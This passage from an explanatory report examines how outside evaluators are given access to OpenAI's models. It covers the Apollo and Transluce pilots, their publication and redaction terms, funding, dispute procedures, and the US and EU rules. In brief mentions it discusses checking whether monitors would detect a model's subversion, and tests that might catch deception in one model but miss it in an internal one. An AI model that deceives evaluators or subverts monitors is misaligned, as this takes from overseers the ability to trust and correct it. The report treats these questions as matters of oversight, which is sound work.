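The reply answers part of the complaint, since the list of approved staff may not restrict evaluators much if OpenAI usually agrees to requests for interviews. But evaluators have to know whom to ask for, and they can find that out much more easily if they can read the internal discussions. Full access to Slack would also expose a great deal of confidential material unrelated to safety, so a reasonable compromise might be to open only the channels where staff discuss the tests and monitors under review.

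Apollo also cannot freely publish what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it from other evidence, such as the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but readers may learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something without learning what it was.

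Employees already had reason to be careful about talking to outsiders. Around the end of September, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the three worked on safety and had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

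If the allegation is true, the harm to outside review depends on what the researchers shared. Every company has to protect trade secrets, and evaluators will get less access if developers think staff leak to them. But if the researchers passed on evidence of danger that OpenAI had kept from its reviewers, dismissing them would discourage the disclosures reviewers most need. A breach of OpenAI's confidentiality rules would not by itself show whether they shared trade secrets or evidence of danger.

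### Who pays

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR also takes no payment for its risk assessments.

An evaluator that isn't paid by the developer has no fee to lose by publishing unfavourable findings. It can still lose access, which may matter just as much if its work depends on that access. Someone else also has to pay its staff. Apollo's pilot alone takes six people for four months, and Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous. If four developers each hosted a team of six all year, that would take 24 full-time evaluators, and donors would have to fund them indefinitely if developers could not.

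Goodfire's position is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that helps debug a model's training is partly responsible for the result. Goodfire's work may make the models safer without giving the public an independent assessment of them.

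OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a company could also use this power to keep out its sharpest critics, so it would help if evaluators disclosed how many of the people they proposed were rejected. OpenAI's rules for the pilots also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

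### What they may publish

Apollo Research's new terms with OpenAI are better than METR's terms in June. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential, and calls this "meta-transparency". Apollo plans one report on what behaviour training rewards and another on tests, internal use and whether monitors would detect subversion. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

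This right makes redactions much less harmful. If Apollo concludes that a monitor works but has to remove the figures, it can tell readers that they are taking the conclusion on trust, although they still can't check it themselves. Without the right, readers might think that Apollo had no figures, or not realise that anything was missing.

Transluce has similar rights, but it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that OpenAI's tests catch deception in a released model but miss it in a newer internal one, its public report could describe only the first result. Much of the case for embedding evaluators is that dangerous behaviour can begin before release, and the public has the fewest other sources of information about unreleased models. OpenAI can fairly say that details of an unreleased model would help competitors, but it could still let Transluce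 publish a general verdict without naming the model or giving its scores.

The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the committee acts on them, the assessment could improve safety even when outsiders never see the evidence.

Timing can also limit what readers learn. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September. One of them gives the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. That argument is weaker when the finding is that a company's tests were poor or its safety claim went too far, because nobody can attack a system with that information and customers may want it before they start to use the model.

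The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside assessments. Transluce will use it to document the terms it worked under. This should let readers compare the OpenAI pilot with a later one at another company without having to piece the terms together from announcements. But the standard covers only the conditions of the work, so an evaluator could meet it and still use weak tests.

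### Who settles disputes

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, and it can also approach the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it belongs to the board of the foundation that oversees the company. Under this procedure, nobody wholly outside OpenAI can order the company to give Transluce a document.

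The committee may well side with evaluators sometimes, since it has a duty to oversee safety, and a board that wants to know about problems has good reason to support the people looking for them. The procedure could also be too slow. Transluce has only six weeks, so if a dispute about one set of transcripts takes two weeks to settle, a third of the pilot will be over before Transluce can start reading them.

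Apollo instead complained publicly. This put pressure on OpenAI, but few evaluators can do it often, because the developer decides whether to invite them back. Chen's disappointed response suggests that going public can hurt an evaluator even when it is in the right. Readers also cannot easily judge who is right from a public argument, because they have not seen what the two sides agreed.

OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. If it lets Transluce publish findings about internal models, it will be a substantial improvement. For now, evaluators' access depends on what they can negotiate, and a developer can offer the next evaluator less.

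### State laws in California and New York

American laws mostly require disclosure, though laws could give outside reviewers firmer rights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 calculations. The law doesn't count a model trained with less computing power as a frontier model, even if it is very capable.

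These developers have to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers the EU's code of practice. It describes procedures for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A reader can compare what OpenAI promises in it with what a system card reports.

When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it has to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can publish this summary in a system card. The law does not require outside evaluators, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they have to say what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five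 years.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives readers some reason to trust plain statements of fact, such as a claim that a developer ran a certain test. It offers little protection against the faults critics found in the 2025 reports. For instance, OpenAI did not explain which score would have put o3 over its biology threshold. This made its conclusion hard to assess, but omitting a threshold is not the same as making a false statement.

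State officials receive some information that the public does not. Under California's SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries concern the period before release, which outside testers usually miss. But they are the developers' own accounts, and SB 53 gives the office no general power to test the models itself.

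SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so an OpenAI researcher who gave METR evidence that a safety report was misleading would have weaker protection under the law than one who gave the same evidence to the attorney general. The attorney general can take the company to court, but METR would probably understand the evidence sooner.

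New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's usual one. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. That office may eventually develop the expertise to question what they submit, but not in time for the models discussed here.

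### The EU's rules and American review before release

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these requirements, and developers that don't sign it have to show in some other way that they comply with the act.

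Developers that sign the code's chapter on safety give a report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, normally by the time they release the model. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed or the developer searches for suitable evaluators and cannot find any. Such evaluators are in short supply, so the second exception could matter a good deal.

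The code also calls for signatories to give some independent evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This would help outsiders repeat tests they cannot run on the public product, such as Anthropic's evaluation of covert influence campaigns. But signatories have to publish only summaries of their safety documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

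Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents, ask for access to source code, and evaluate a model either directly or through independent experts. No private evaluator has comparable powers. An expert appointed by the Commission would not need the developer's approval to publish a criticism, or have to worry about being invited back, though confidentiality rules would still apply.

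Constantin points out that the Commission's powers to evaluate a model begin only once the model is on the market. The Commission could not have used them to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, and may never be able to use them on a model that a company keeps for its own staff. A developer must notify the Commission when a model passes a certain level of training computation, so officials may know about a powerful model some time before they can test it.

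The US federal government reviews some models before release, but only if the developer agrees. Greg Brockman told reporters in September that officials had looked at Astra and asked for no changes. His remark is weaker evidence than it may sound, because the framework for these reviews expressly states that they are not a form of approval. Officials might have found nothing wrong, or they might have lacked the time or access to find problems. To tell which, readers would need to know what officials tested and for how long.

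OpenAI has argued that the government should not lead oversight because it lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. According to Faisal, OpenAI proposes outside assessors such as Apollo instead. The concern about expertise is reasonable, since even specialist organisations struggle to find enough staff. But a government can hire specialists and give them legal powers, as the European Commission can. No American law entitles Apollo to the training records it wants from OpenAI, so the scope of its assessment depends on what the two negotiate.
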